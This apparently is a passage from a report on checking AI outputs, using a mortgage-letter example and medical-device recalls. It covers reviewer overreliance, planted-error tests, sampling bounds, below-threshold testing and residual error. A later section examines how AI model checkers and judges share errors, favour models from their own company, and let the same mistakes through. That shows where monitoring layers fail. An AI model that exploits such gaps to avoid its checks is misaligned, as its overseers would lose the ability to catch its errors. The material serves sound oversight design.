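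A lighter version asks the reviewer to examine the AI's reasoning. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several such prompts in AI-assisted writing. Asking people to check the AI's assumptions reduced overreliance without increasing their mental effort. Participants thought "what if" questions were more helpful, but these worked less consistently, so reviewers' opinions of a remedy are a poor guide to whether it works.

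### Highlighting doubtful outputs

A system can also direct the reviewer's attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the advice for three of them. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each answer, a numeric score and a red, amber or green light. Three AI models from different families rated each answer, and their average rating set the light.

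Physicians who received both the general accuracy figure and the individual ratings scored 7.6 points higher (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9), but the trial cannot show which of the two helped. Each rating applied to a whole answer. Highlighting a single doubtful passage might save more time, but it could lead the reviewer to skip the rest of the text. If the rating models make the same mistake as the first model, they will rate a wrong answer as reliable.

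Explaining the AI's reasoning has a weaker record. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the explanation took less effort than solving the task. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also describes a study in which explanations that contained errors still made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis. For the mortgage employee, a short calculation he can check would be more useful than a paragraph on why the old payment still applies.

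### Planting known errors and limiting caseload

Planting known errors among real outputs makes errors less rare, so reviewers have more reason to stay alert. Epping and colleagues tested a version of this with 290 people on a website where users compete to label medical images. A third of the images had known answers, and users learned at once whether they had labelled those correctly. In every group, 20% of the remaining images showed cancerous cells. When 20% of the known images did too, users missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells in the remaining images. When the share among the known images was 50%, users missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

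Every group received known images and feedback, so the experiment measured the effect of the mix, not of planting itself. It does suggest that a bank can change how suspicious its reviewers are without changing the real letters. More suspicious reviewers will also hold back more correct letters. The bank's software must withdraw every planted letter, whatever the reviewer decides.

Limiting caseload is the most obvious remedy for fatigue, but these experiments did not measure its effect. The minimum time needed for review is easier to estimate. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that pace, 40 notes take three hours. A hospital that sets aside one hour for them allows only 90 seconds per note and should not expect the same quality of review. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*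 proposes that the AI give no advice on some cases, which would spare people the effort of evaluating it but leave them to handle those cases without help.

### Does approval improve on the AI alone?

The case for human approval is strongest when the AI makes many errors that a competent reader can see. According to *For the record*, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers may also have information that the system lacks, such as what the patient said in the room. Even a simple reading can help, as in Everett and colleagues' trial, where the AI stated that a patient had a fever and a physician pointed out that the recorded temperature was only 99.6°F.

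The case against approval is that reviewers also reject correct outputs. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors did better with the AI than without it, but they were less accurate than the AI alone on the same decisions (82.6% compared with 87.5%). They reached the right answer in 31 cases where the AI was wrong, but a wrong answer in 67 cases where it was right. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of either group of physicians using it.

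A reviewer improves on the AI if this condition holds:

e × s > (1 − e) × h

In this formula, e is the AI's error rate, s is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and h is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer makes wrong. For the dermatology physicians, s was 31/92, or 34%, and h was 67/644, or 10%, so approval helps only if the AI is wrong more than about 24% of the time. With GPT-5, the same retrieval system was wrong on only 7% of a larger set of multiple-choice questions. But with Llama 4, the model the doctors had used, it was wrong on 38% of open-ended questions about newly published cases. The doctors might well have improved on its answers to those questions, although their own s and h would probably have changed too.

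The comparison also leaves out some features of real work. A reviewer who rejects a letter can send it to a specialist, so a mistaken rejection may cause only a delay. And some errors do much more harm than others, so human approval could be worthwhile even if it lowers average accuracy.

Approval also takes time that the AI was supposed to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a large study in which errors and unnecessary details in AI-drafted messages gave physicians more editing to do. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found inconsistent time savings in live pilots. Clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used.

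### What a low override rate means

Many firms record an override rate, which is how often reviewers change or reject an AI output. An override here stops the AI's output, whereas staff who overrode an infusion pump's warning let the dose go ahead. If reviewers override only 2% of letters, the system may be very good, or the reviewers may be approving letters without reading them.

Suppose two banks each review 1,000 letters and override 18. Each bank also plants 50 letters with known errors to test how attentive its reviewers are.

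| | Good system, attentive reviewers | Poor system, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong letters among 1,000 | 20 | 180 |
| Share of wrong letters caught | 90% | 10% |
| Letters overridden | 18 | 18 |
| Wrong letters sent | 2 | 162 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 50 | 45 | 5 |

The override rate is 1.8% at both banks, but the planted errors reveal the difference. They also let each bank estimate how often its system is wrong. If reviewers catch a share s of wrong letters and mistakenly override a share f of correct ones, the override rate o is:

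o = e × s + (1 − e) × f

Solving for the error rate gives e = (o − f) / (s − f). The reviewers in the table never override a correct letter, so f is 0. The estimated error rate is 1.8%/90%, or 2%, at one bank and 1.8%/10%, or 18%, at the other. In practice, a bank would also have to estimate f by including letters it knows to be correct. Fifty planted errors also give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If reviewers catch 45, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%.

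A high override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careful either. Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. Clinicians who edit nearly every draft may shorten it or change its tone but leave a wrong dose in place. A firm can learn more from the reasons for overrides than from their number.

It is harder to show that automation bias affected a particular decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the EU's AI law, concludes that expert testimony is the only viable way to prove such an effect for now. One difficulty is that people may disagree about the correct outcome, such as what counts as fair in hiring. Tests that use planted errors have the same limit, because someone has to know the right answer in advance. They work poorly for judgements such as which of two applicants deserves a loan, though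 they work well for payments that anyone can recalculate.

Planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. If the mortgage bank planted only misspelled names and wrong account numbers, its reviewers could catch every one and still approve the £990 letter.

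## What does review after the action find that earlier checks cannot?

The bank's software and its employee both missed the mistake in the £990 letter, but a shortfall on the borrower's account revealed it months later. Review after the action can find errors that become visible only through their consequences. Reviewers can also compare thousands of outputs at once and estimate how many errors the earlier checks missed. How much a firm learns depends on how it chooses the outputs to review.

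### Five ways to review past outputs

In a full retrospective review, people or software examine every output from a given period. If the reviewers made no mistakes, this would give the exact number of errors. But reading takes so long that people can review every output only for short periods, small volumes or very serious outputs. Software can review them all quickly once the bank knows what to look for. For example, it could recalculate the payment in every letter the bank has sent, but this would find only wrong payments. A health service can start with full review and move to samples later, as Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals does.

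Random sampling gives every output the same chance of selection, so the error rate in the sample is a fair estimate of the rate among all outputs, including kinds of error that nobody expected. But a random sample contains few rare errors and few cases from small groups. When one request in ten came from borrowers outside the relief scheme, a random sample of 300 letters would have included only about 30 to those borrowers.

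Risk-targeted sampling concentrates on outputs that are more likely to be wrong or that would do more harm. Suppose the bank sends 10,000 letters and reviews 200, half of them to borrowers outside the scheme:

| Borrowers | Letters sent | Letters reviewed | Errors found | Estimated errors among all letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the scheme | 1,000 | 100 | 12 | 120 |
| On the scheme | 9,000 | 100 | 1 | 90 |
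| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 13 | 210 |

The review finds 13 errors, whereas a random sample of 200 letters would have contained about four. To estimate the error rate across all its letters, the bank has to scale up each group separately, which gives 210 errors, or 2.1%. Using the raw sample rate of 13/200, or 6.5%, would be a mistake. The estimate of 90 errors in letters to borrowers on the scheme is very rough because it rests on a single wrong letter. The true number could plausibly be anywhere from a handful to nearly 500. If the bank had reviewed only letters to borrowers outside the scheme, it would have had no estimate for the others.

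A firm can also compare predictions with outcomes, which US bank regulators call outcomes analysis. Suppose an AI system gives each of 2,000 borrowers a 3% chance of default, and 100 of them default. The system predicted about 60, so it underestimated the risk by more than chance would explain. Nobody could have found this fault by reading one loan file, because a borrower with a 3% risk can still default.

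This method works only where an outcome exists. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The action can also change the outcome. If a doctor treats a patient because of an AI warning and the patient stays well, the warning may look like a false alarm.

Complaints and incident reports come from people who have noticed something wrong, so they can reveal problems that no reviewer thought to look for. But they cannot give an error rate. Ten complaints could mean 50 wrong letters if one affected borrower in five complains, or 500 if only one in 50 does. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suggested in 2024 that generative AI in medical devices be monitored through periodic review of chat transcripts, error reports to the manufacturer and a central database of errors. In August 2026 ECRI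 (2026), a patient-safety nonprofit, extended its problem-reporting network to cover AI errors.

### What a clean sample can prove

Suppose a perfect reviewer reads n randomly chosen letters and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, each letter has a chance of 1 − p of being correct, so the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean sample would have had only a 5% chance:

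(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small error rates, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If the bank checks 300 letters and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%. To lower that bound to 0.1%, it would need to check 3,000 letters and find no errors. The bound hardly depends on how many letters the bank sent, as long as the sample is a small part of the total. A bank that sent a million letters could therefore find no errors in a sample of 300 and still have sent about 10,000 wrong letters.

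If the reviewer finds one error, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and with two errors it becomes about 6.3. One error in 300 letters therefore puts the upper bound at about 1.6%, although the best estimate is 0.3%. Reviewers also miss errors. If they catch a share s of them and find none in a sample of n letters, the bound is 3/(n × s). For a reviewer who catches half of all errors and finds none in 300 letters, the bound is 2%.

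A sample with no errors puts a much looser bound on the error rate for a small group than for the whole. If 30 of the 300 letters went to borrowers outside the scheme, the bank can say only that fewer than about 10% of letters to those borrowers are wrong, which could still be a serious problem.

A related calculation shows how quickly regular sampling will reveal a fault. The chance of seeing at least one error in n letters is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If the bank reviews 100 letters a week and one in 200 is wrong, the chance in a given week is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%, even with a perfect reviewer. The chance depends strongly on both the error rate and the sample size:

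| Letters reviewed in a week | 1 in 50 wrong | 1 in 200 wrong | 1 in 1,000 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87% | 39% | 10% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 78% | 26% |
| 600 | over 99.9% | 95% | 45% |

If the bank reviews 100 letters a week and one in 200 is wrong, it needs six weeks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong letter. If it sends 10,000 letters a week, about 300 wrong ones will have gone out by then. If the reviewer catches only half of the errors, the chance of finding one in any given week drops to 22% and the wait rises to 12 weeks.

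Small samples are even worse at revealing a change in the error rate. If the rate doubled from one in 200 to one in 100, more than a third of weekly samples would still contain no errors. One wrong letter in a sample would not prove an increase either, since the bank should expect to see one fairly often at the old rate.

### Testing what the system did not flag

Some AI decisions leave no letter or report to sample. For example, banks use software that scores each payment for signs of money laundering and alerts an investigator if the score passes a threshold. Payments that score below the threshold go through without anyone looking at them.

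The bank can review the alerts, which is known as above-the-line testing, to learn how many were justified. Sardine, a company that sells fraud-detection software, points out that this review doesn't cover suspicious payments the software failed to flag. The bank needs below-the-line testing to look for those. Sardine describes this as investigators taking a sample of payments that scored just under the threshold and deciding whether any should have raised an alert. If they keep finding suspicious ones, the threshold is too high.

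Hawk, another software company, gives the example of a bank rule with a threshold of $5,000. The bank reruns the rule at $4,500 and $4,000, compares the results with those at higher thresholds, and adopts $5,500 as the most efficient. The benefit is that investigators waste less time. Hawk says the bank also finds more suspicious activity, but raising a threshold can only reduce the number of payments the rule flags.

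The sampling formula shows how far a below-the-line test can go. Suppose a bank processes a million payments in a month and its investigators review some from each range of scores:

| Score | Payments | Reviewed | Suspicious payments found | Estimated suspicious payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 2,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 500 | 5 | 100 |
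| Far below the threshold | 988,000 | 1,000 | 0 | Anywhere from 0 to about 3,000 |

From the alerts alone, the bank knows only that 10% of them were justified. The sample just below the threshold suggests that the software missed about 100 suspicious payments there, so it caught at most about two-thirds of the total. The sample from far below the threshold was clean, but as many as 3 in 1,000 of the 988,000 payments there could still be suspicious. That would be nearly 3,000 payments, so the bank can't rule out that its software misses most of the laundering. A new method of laundering might produce very low scores, so the bank is more likely to learn of it from a police enquiry than from a sample near the threshold.

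Investigators also rarely find out whether a suspicious payment was criminal. Protiviti, a consultancy, suggests comparing the test results with known warning signs and with the suspicious activity reports the bank has filed. This helps keep judgements consistent, but many of those reports began as alerts from the same software, so they may have the same gaps.

Other suppressed outputs need their own tests. A hospital can sample scans that an AI tool did not mark as urgent, and an insurer can sample claims that its system did not query. A bank that uses hard blocks should sample the blocked letters too, or it won't know how many were correct.

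Below-the-line sampling can also measure how well people check outputs before approving them. Suppose employees stop 90 wrong letters and approve 9,900. The quality team rereads 500 of the approved letters and finds two wrong, which suggests about 40 wrong letters among all 9,900. The employees therefore caught about 90 of 130 wrong letters, a sensitivity of 69%. This estimate uses real errors, unlike the test with planted ones, but its accuracy depends on the second reading. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, questioned how much protection a nominal human review of AI X-ray readings gives. A hospital that requires a clinician to look at each image also has to audit whether the clinician's check works.

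### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Medical device recalls provide a public record of faults found after a regulator allowed a product onto the market. Most AI-enabled devices in the US reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. This pathway does not require a prospective trial on patients. If the manufacturer later finds a fault, it may recall the device, which can mean either correcting or withdrawing it.

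For *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues searched the FDA's recall database for 950 AI-enabled devices and found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%). They counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as a separate recall event, so one fault could produce several of the 182 events they reported. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of those events.

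Of the 182 events, 79 (43.4%) occurred within 12 months of clearance, about twice the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. This comparison may exaggerate the difference, because devices cleared after 2022 had little follow-up and their later recalls had not yet happened. The study's survival estimates, which allow for this, still imply that recalls are concentrated early. Manufacturers recall an estimated 3.4% of devices in the first year, another 3.1% over the next two years and 1.7% over the two years after that.

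Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (plausible range 1.6 to 4.7), and devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push companies to launch too soon. Public companies may also sell more devices, which would give more users the chance to notice faults. The study did not adjust for sales. A device with no recalls may be sound, or it may have had few users to find its faults.

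A spokesperson for the US Department of Health and Human Services told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's figures. A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), broadly supports the findings but shows a weaker link between recalls and validation. It followed 903 devices up to August 2024, by which time manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%). Half of those recalls came within 458 days of authorisation.

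Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices that had no clinical performance study and 2.6% of devices that had one. Adjusting for other characteristics removed much of this gap. For a typical device with no reported problems, the estimated one-year recall risk was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the plausible ranges overlapped almost completely. Missing information about a study raised the rate of recall by an estimated 39%, but the data were also consistent with no increase.

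The studies show that faults often surface after authorisation, and often in the first year or two, but neither study counted AI errors specifically. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only devices. Some of these recalls probably concerned a physical part.

### FDA policy on monitoring and changes

The FDA has no final general guidance on how manufacturers should monitor AI devices in use. Its January 2025 draft, quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, advised that manufacturers should generally have a plan to monitor performance after launch, because performance "may change or degrade over time". Such plans would cover how to collect data, look for causes of performance changes, such as a shift in inputs, and deploy corrections, according to Fenwick's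 *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the draft was still not final in October 2026, when the FDA made completing it a priority for the next 12 months.

The FDA's policy on changes to AI devices is more developed. An AI tool may need retraining after launch, but a significant change to a device can require a new submission to the FDA. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get approval for planned changes in advance. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. For example, the maker of a tool that detects bleeding on head scans might plan to retrain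 it on images from new scanners and specify the accuracy the new version must reach.

If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one, but it must carry them out exactly as planned, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes. RAPS describes a study covering 2023 to 2025 which found that most manufacturers of AI devices do not use these plans. A plan also covers only changes the manufacturer foresaw. Review after the action is especially useful for finding faults nobody foresaw, and correcting those may still require a new submission.

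The FDA has asked for views on accepting more uncertainty about generative AI devices before launch in exchange for robust monitoring afterwards, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) lists monitoring options that include repeating standard tests periodically, having clinicians review samples of outputs and watching for declining performance. Lenz, who advises device companies, says the FDA has long allowed for this trade-off in principle but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

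One difficulty with this trade-off is that a manufacturer could not use a small monthly sample to settle a doubt about rare but dangerous errors. By the sampling formula, clinicians who review 100 outputs a month and find no errors need 30 months to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one output in 1,000 is wrong. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* stresses that it is a discussion paper, neither guidance nor a proposed change of policy. It had drawn more than 500 comments by November, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

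The FDA has also given ECRI a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in hospitals. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the project will analyse more than 12 months of data from a group of US hospitals and publish the results on public dashboards. More than 1,600 AI devices have FDA authorisation, and until now hospitals have tracked failures mainly through their own separate reports. Pooling cases helps because one hospital may see too few to tell a rare fault from chance. Recruitment of hospitals runs until March 2027, so the dashboards will not appear soon.

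### What later review still misses

Review after the action may come too late to prevent harm. In the study by Ren and colleagues, half of the recalled devices had been on the market for at least 15 months, and a recall cannot reverse a treatment that followed a wrong reading. Finding a fault also doesn't guarantee a quick remedy. Lee and colleagues found that 108 of the 182 recall events were still open when their study ended, 20 of them after more than three years.

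Outcomes may also arrive too late to be useful. A lender that waits three years to see which borrowers default may be judging a version of the system it has already replaced. Often nobody collects the outcome. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that the overwhelming majority of AI devices cleared by the FDA have no linked prospective evaluation of how patients fared.

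Incident reports have large gaps. Ren and colleagues searched an FDA database of problem reports and the safety notices of 18 European countries. They found no matching report or notice for 22 of the 43 recalled devices, and the reports for another nine had too little information to classify the problem. The missing reports do not prove that users failed to report problems, because a manufacturer may have found the fault first, and a search by name can miss reports that name a device differently. But anyone relying only on those sources would have had no warning about roughly half of the recalled devices.

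People cannot report errors they do not recognise. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), patient-facing AI may need stronger controls because patients often lack the expertise to spot mistakes. The same lack of expertise makes their complaints a weak source of evidence. The mortgage borrower complained because a shortfall appeared on her account, but a borrower who was wrongly refused a payment pause might assume the refusal was correct.

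Reviewers can also go wrong if they read the AI's reasoning before they judge the case. A stored explanation shows which facts the system used, but a reviewer who starts with it may only check whether it is coherent and never work out the answer independently. In the experiments on approval, pathologists moved towards an AI's estimate even after making their own. The experiments did not include auditors, who have more time and are looking for faults, so the effect may be smaller in later review.

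As with approval, it may help if reviewers reach their own answer first and consult the AI's reasoning only if the answers differ, to find out why. Knowing the outcome can also distort a reviewer's judgement. A doctor who knows that a patient later had a brain haemorrhage may think the signs were obvious on the first scan. To find out whether the original reading was reasonable, a hospital should have someone judge the scan without knowing what happened next.

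Comparing the findings of two independent reviewers can help estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose one finds 12 errors in a set of letters and the other finds 10, including eight of the first reviewer's 12. The second reviewer appears to catch about two-thirds of errors, so the set probably contains about 15. Together they found 14, so they probably missed about one. The estimate is too low if both tend to miss the same errors. For example, if neither knows that interest builds up during a payment pause, both will accept every £990 letter, and the estimate will not include those errors.

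### Correcting past cases and changing the check

When a reviewer finds the £990 error, the bank has to find out who else received a similar letter. Recalculating the payment in every letter about a payment pause is safer than searching for the same sentence, which would miss letters that made the same mistake in different words. The bank should check letters from the date when the system first wrote to borrowers outside the relief scheme, which may be long before the first complaint. The bank should then contact every affected borrower, including those who have not complained, and correct their accounts.

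The search can miss cases, for example if the software cannot read the payment in some letters. The bank can test for this by checking a sample of the letters that the search did not select. If a sample of 300 contains no such error, probably fewer than about 1% of the remaining letters have it, and the bank can decide whether that is low enough.

The finding should also change the pre-action check. The bank's software could recalculate the payment instead of comparing each letter with the loan record. The new rule would have to account for borrowers on the relief scheme, whose payments do return to the old amount. Those borrowers now make four in ten requests, so a rule without this provision would block up to 40% of letters by mistake.

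The bank can discover such a problem by running the new rule on old letters before using it. *Post-Implementation Testing, Tuning, and Validation*, part of the rulebook of the United Arab Emirates' central bank (CBUAE), sets out this practice for anti-money-laundering software. Under it, banks should test proposed changes on sample or historical data before they go live, and should keep testing existing rules against past transactions. Testers should have enough expertise and be suitably independent of the system's developers.

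The mortgage bank can also add the £990 letter to its validation cases and plant similar errors among the drafts that employees approve. After the new rule takes effect, the quality team has to start a new sample, because letters from before the change are weak evidence of the error rate after it.

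## How much protection do the layers give together?

A bank that checks its letters before sending them and reviews some of them afterwards will still leave some customers with uncorrected mistakes. The error that remains after every layer has acted is called residual error. A simple formula gives a first estimate of it, which is too low if the layers tend to miss the same errors, as they often do.

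### Calculating residual error

The residual error rate is:

e × (1 − d₁) × (1 − s × d₂ × r)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| e | Share of outputs that are wrong before any check | 2% |
| d₁ | Sensitivity of the pre-action check | 70% |
| s | Share of outputs that people review afterwards | 10% |
| d₂ | Sensitivity of the later review | 80% |
| r | Share of errors found in that review whose harm the bank can reverse | 50% |

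Multiplying e by (1 − d₁) gives the share of outputs that are wrong and get past the pre-action check. The last bracket removes the errors that someone later reviews, recognises and corrects.

Suppose the mortgage bank's system drafts 100,000 letters a year. The table compares a 10% sample with a review of every letter:

| | 10% sample | Full review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 2,000 | 2,000 |
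| Wrong letters sent | 600 | 600 |
| Errors found afterwards | 48 | 480 |
| Errors whose harm the bank reverses | 24 | 240 |
| Errors remaining | 576 | 360 |

Reviewing the sample repairs only 24 of the 600 errors. Without any later review, the bank could get the same result by raising the sensitivity of its pre-action check from 70% to 71.2%, or match full review by raising it to 82%. Even flawless reviewers who read every letter would leave 300 errors unrepaired, because the bank can reverse the harm in only half of the cases they find.

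### Finding the cause of many errors

A small sample is much more useful when many errors have the same cause. Suppose half of the 600 wrong letters, or 25 a month, come from one fault: the system tells borrowers outside the relief scheme that their payments won't change. The sample contains two or three of these letters in a typical month, and reviewers recognise about two. After four months they have found about eight letters with the same mistake, and the bank corrects the system. The bank then recalculates the payments in its old letters, finds all 100 with this mistake, and reverses the harm in half of those cases.

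| | Errors expected in the year | Prevented by the correction | Harm reversed | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off errors | 300 | 0 | 12 | 288 |
| Errors from the fault | 300 | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 600 | 200 | 62 | 338 |

The bank ends the year with 338 errors, fewer than the 360 it would have if it reread every letter but treated each mistake as a separate case. Full review would reveal the fault sooner but take ten times as much reading.

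This benefit depends on reviewers asking why a letter was wrong, not just correcting it. It also depends on how common the fault is. If the fault produced one wrong letter a month, each would have an 8% chance of being both sampled and recognised, so the bank would have a 37% chance of finding none of the year's 12.

### When layers miss the same errors

The calculation assumed that later reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the outputs they review. The bank may have measured that figure on a mixture of easy and hard errors. But later reviewers can find only the errors that the pre-action check missed, which are likely to be harder to catch. If reviewers catch only 40% of these, they find 24 errors in the 10% sample, the bank reverses 12, and 588 remain. With full review, 480 remain.

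Reviewers can catch 80% of all errors and still catch only 40% of those that get past the first check:

| Type of error | Wrong drafts | First check catches | Wrong letters sent | Reviewers would catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in the letter, such as a wrong name | 1,500 | 90% | 150 | 100% |
| Requires knowledge of how interest builds up | 500 | 10% | 450 | 20% |
| All errors | 2,000 | 70% | 600 | 80% of all errors, 40% of those sent |

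The first check removes most of the easy errors, so three-quarters of those it misses are interest errors, which reviewers are also bad at spotting. The residual-error formula still works if d₂ is the reviewers' sensitivity to errors the first check missed. The bank can measure this by testing reviewers on such errors, including any found through complaints.

The same table shows why a check with low overall sensitivity can be the better one to add. A second reader with the reviewers' skills who read each letter before it went out would stop 240 of the 600 wrong letters. Software that recalculated payments and caught 90% of the interest errors would stop 405, even though it would catch only 22.5% of all errors.

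Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers miss the same error:

m₁ × m₂ + ρ × √(m₁ × (1 − m₁)) × √(m₂ × (1 − m₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the shares of errors that each checker misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If the misses are independent, ρ is 0 and only the first term remains. If one checker misses 10% of errors and the other misses 5%, then 0.5% of errors would get past both. At worst, 5% would get past both, because the weaker checker would miss every error that the better one missed. The bank's layers miss 30% and 20% of errors, so 6% would get past both if the layers were independent. In the table, 18% get past both, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.65.

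Several common causes can produce such a correlation:

- **Data:** The bank's software and its employee both relied on a loan record that showed £990.
- **Model:** If the bank asks the model that drafted a letter to check it, the model may repeat its own misunderstanding.
- **Guideline:** If the procedure manual states that payments always return to their old level, the system's instructions, the employee and the quality reviewer may all follow it.
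- **Training:** Staff who took the same course may all be unaware that interest builds up during a pause.

A later reviewer can avoid some of these causes by using information that did not exist when the letter was sent, such as the shortfall on the borrower's account.

### AI models that check other AI models

Firms often hope to avoid shared errors by using a different company's model as the checker. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how different such models are, using results from more than 350 of them. In one set of multiple-choice results covering 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In a larger set covering 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

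A checking model that makes a different mistake from the model it checks can still be useful, because the disagreement draws attention to the output. The danger is that both models make the same mistake and therefore agree. In an extreme case, Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the companies have announced no connection.

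Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A bank that upgrades both its drafting model and its checking model may therefore see fewer errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors could be common to both models.

Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. It underrated more accurate models because it marked correct answers wrong when its own answer would have been different. Some graders especially overrated models from their own company. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) raises the same concern about clinical text, where a model may give high marks to errors that its whole family fails to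 detect.

Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 models to judge whether short statements were true, and counted how often two models accepted the same false one. On average, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false statements. When the researchers used classifiers that read the models' internal activity instead of their written answers, the figure fell to 9.1%. The classifiers were more accurate, but their errors were at least as strongly correlated.

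Using models from different families helped little. With one type of classifier, it reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. For a bank choosing between checkers, a checker's accuracy on the bank's own letters is probably a better guide than who developed it. The test covered only fixed statements, and Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may be more strongly correlated when one model judges text that another wrote.

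They also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A firm can give each model a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false one, the test misses the error because their answers are consistent. For example, two models would pass if they both wrongly accepted that a borrower's payment will stay at £990 and rejected that it will rise.

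Adding more models does not solve the problem of shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding by Kohli (2026) that a panel of nine leading models provides only about as much information as two independent votes. A standard formula for averages shows how this can happen. If the errors of every pair of judges have correlation ρ, averaging n judges is about as reliable as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) independent ones. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, that is 9/4.52, or about two. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise this number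 above 1/0.44, or about 2.3.

Changing the type of AI may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a different kind of AI judge. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors one decision model made, and running one kind of judge after the other brought only small gains. The paper lists several possible reasons, including similar training and disagreement among the people who supplied the reference grades. If a reference grade was wrong, two judges could both be right and still appear to share an error.

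*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, compared with 0.1–0.3 between human forecasters. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. The human figures come from earlier studies, so the true difference between people and models may be smaller.

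### Do people check less carefully when someone else checks too?

People may put less effort into a task when they share it, which psychologists call social loafing. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested for this with a task that imitated breast-cancer screening. Participants searched 320 blurred images for a letter E that rarely appeared, using a tool that sharpened one small area at a time. The tool recorded how long they searched and how much of each image they examined.

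In the first experiment, 20 people worked alone, while 40 believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair. Nobody saw a partner's marks. The people in pairs searched for about as long, and examined about as much of each image, as those working alone. People working alone found 40% of the targets, and pairs found 71%. Two independent people who each find 40% would together find 64%, so the second inspection added about as much as would be expected from independent inspectors. Pairs also raised more false alarms, averaging 3.0 per pair compared with 1.6 per person working alone.

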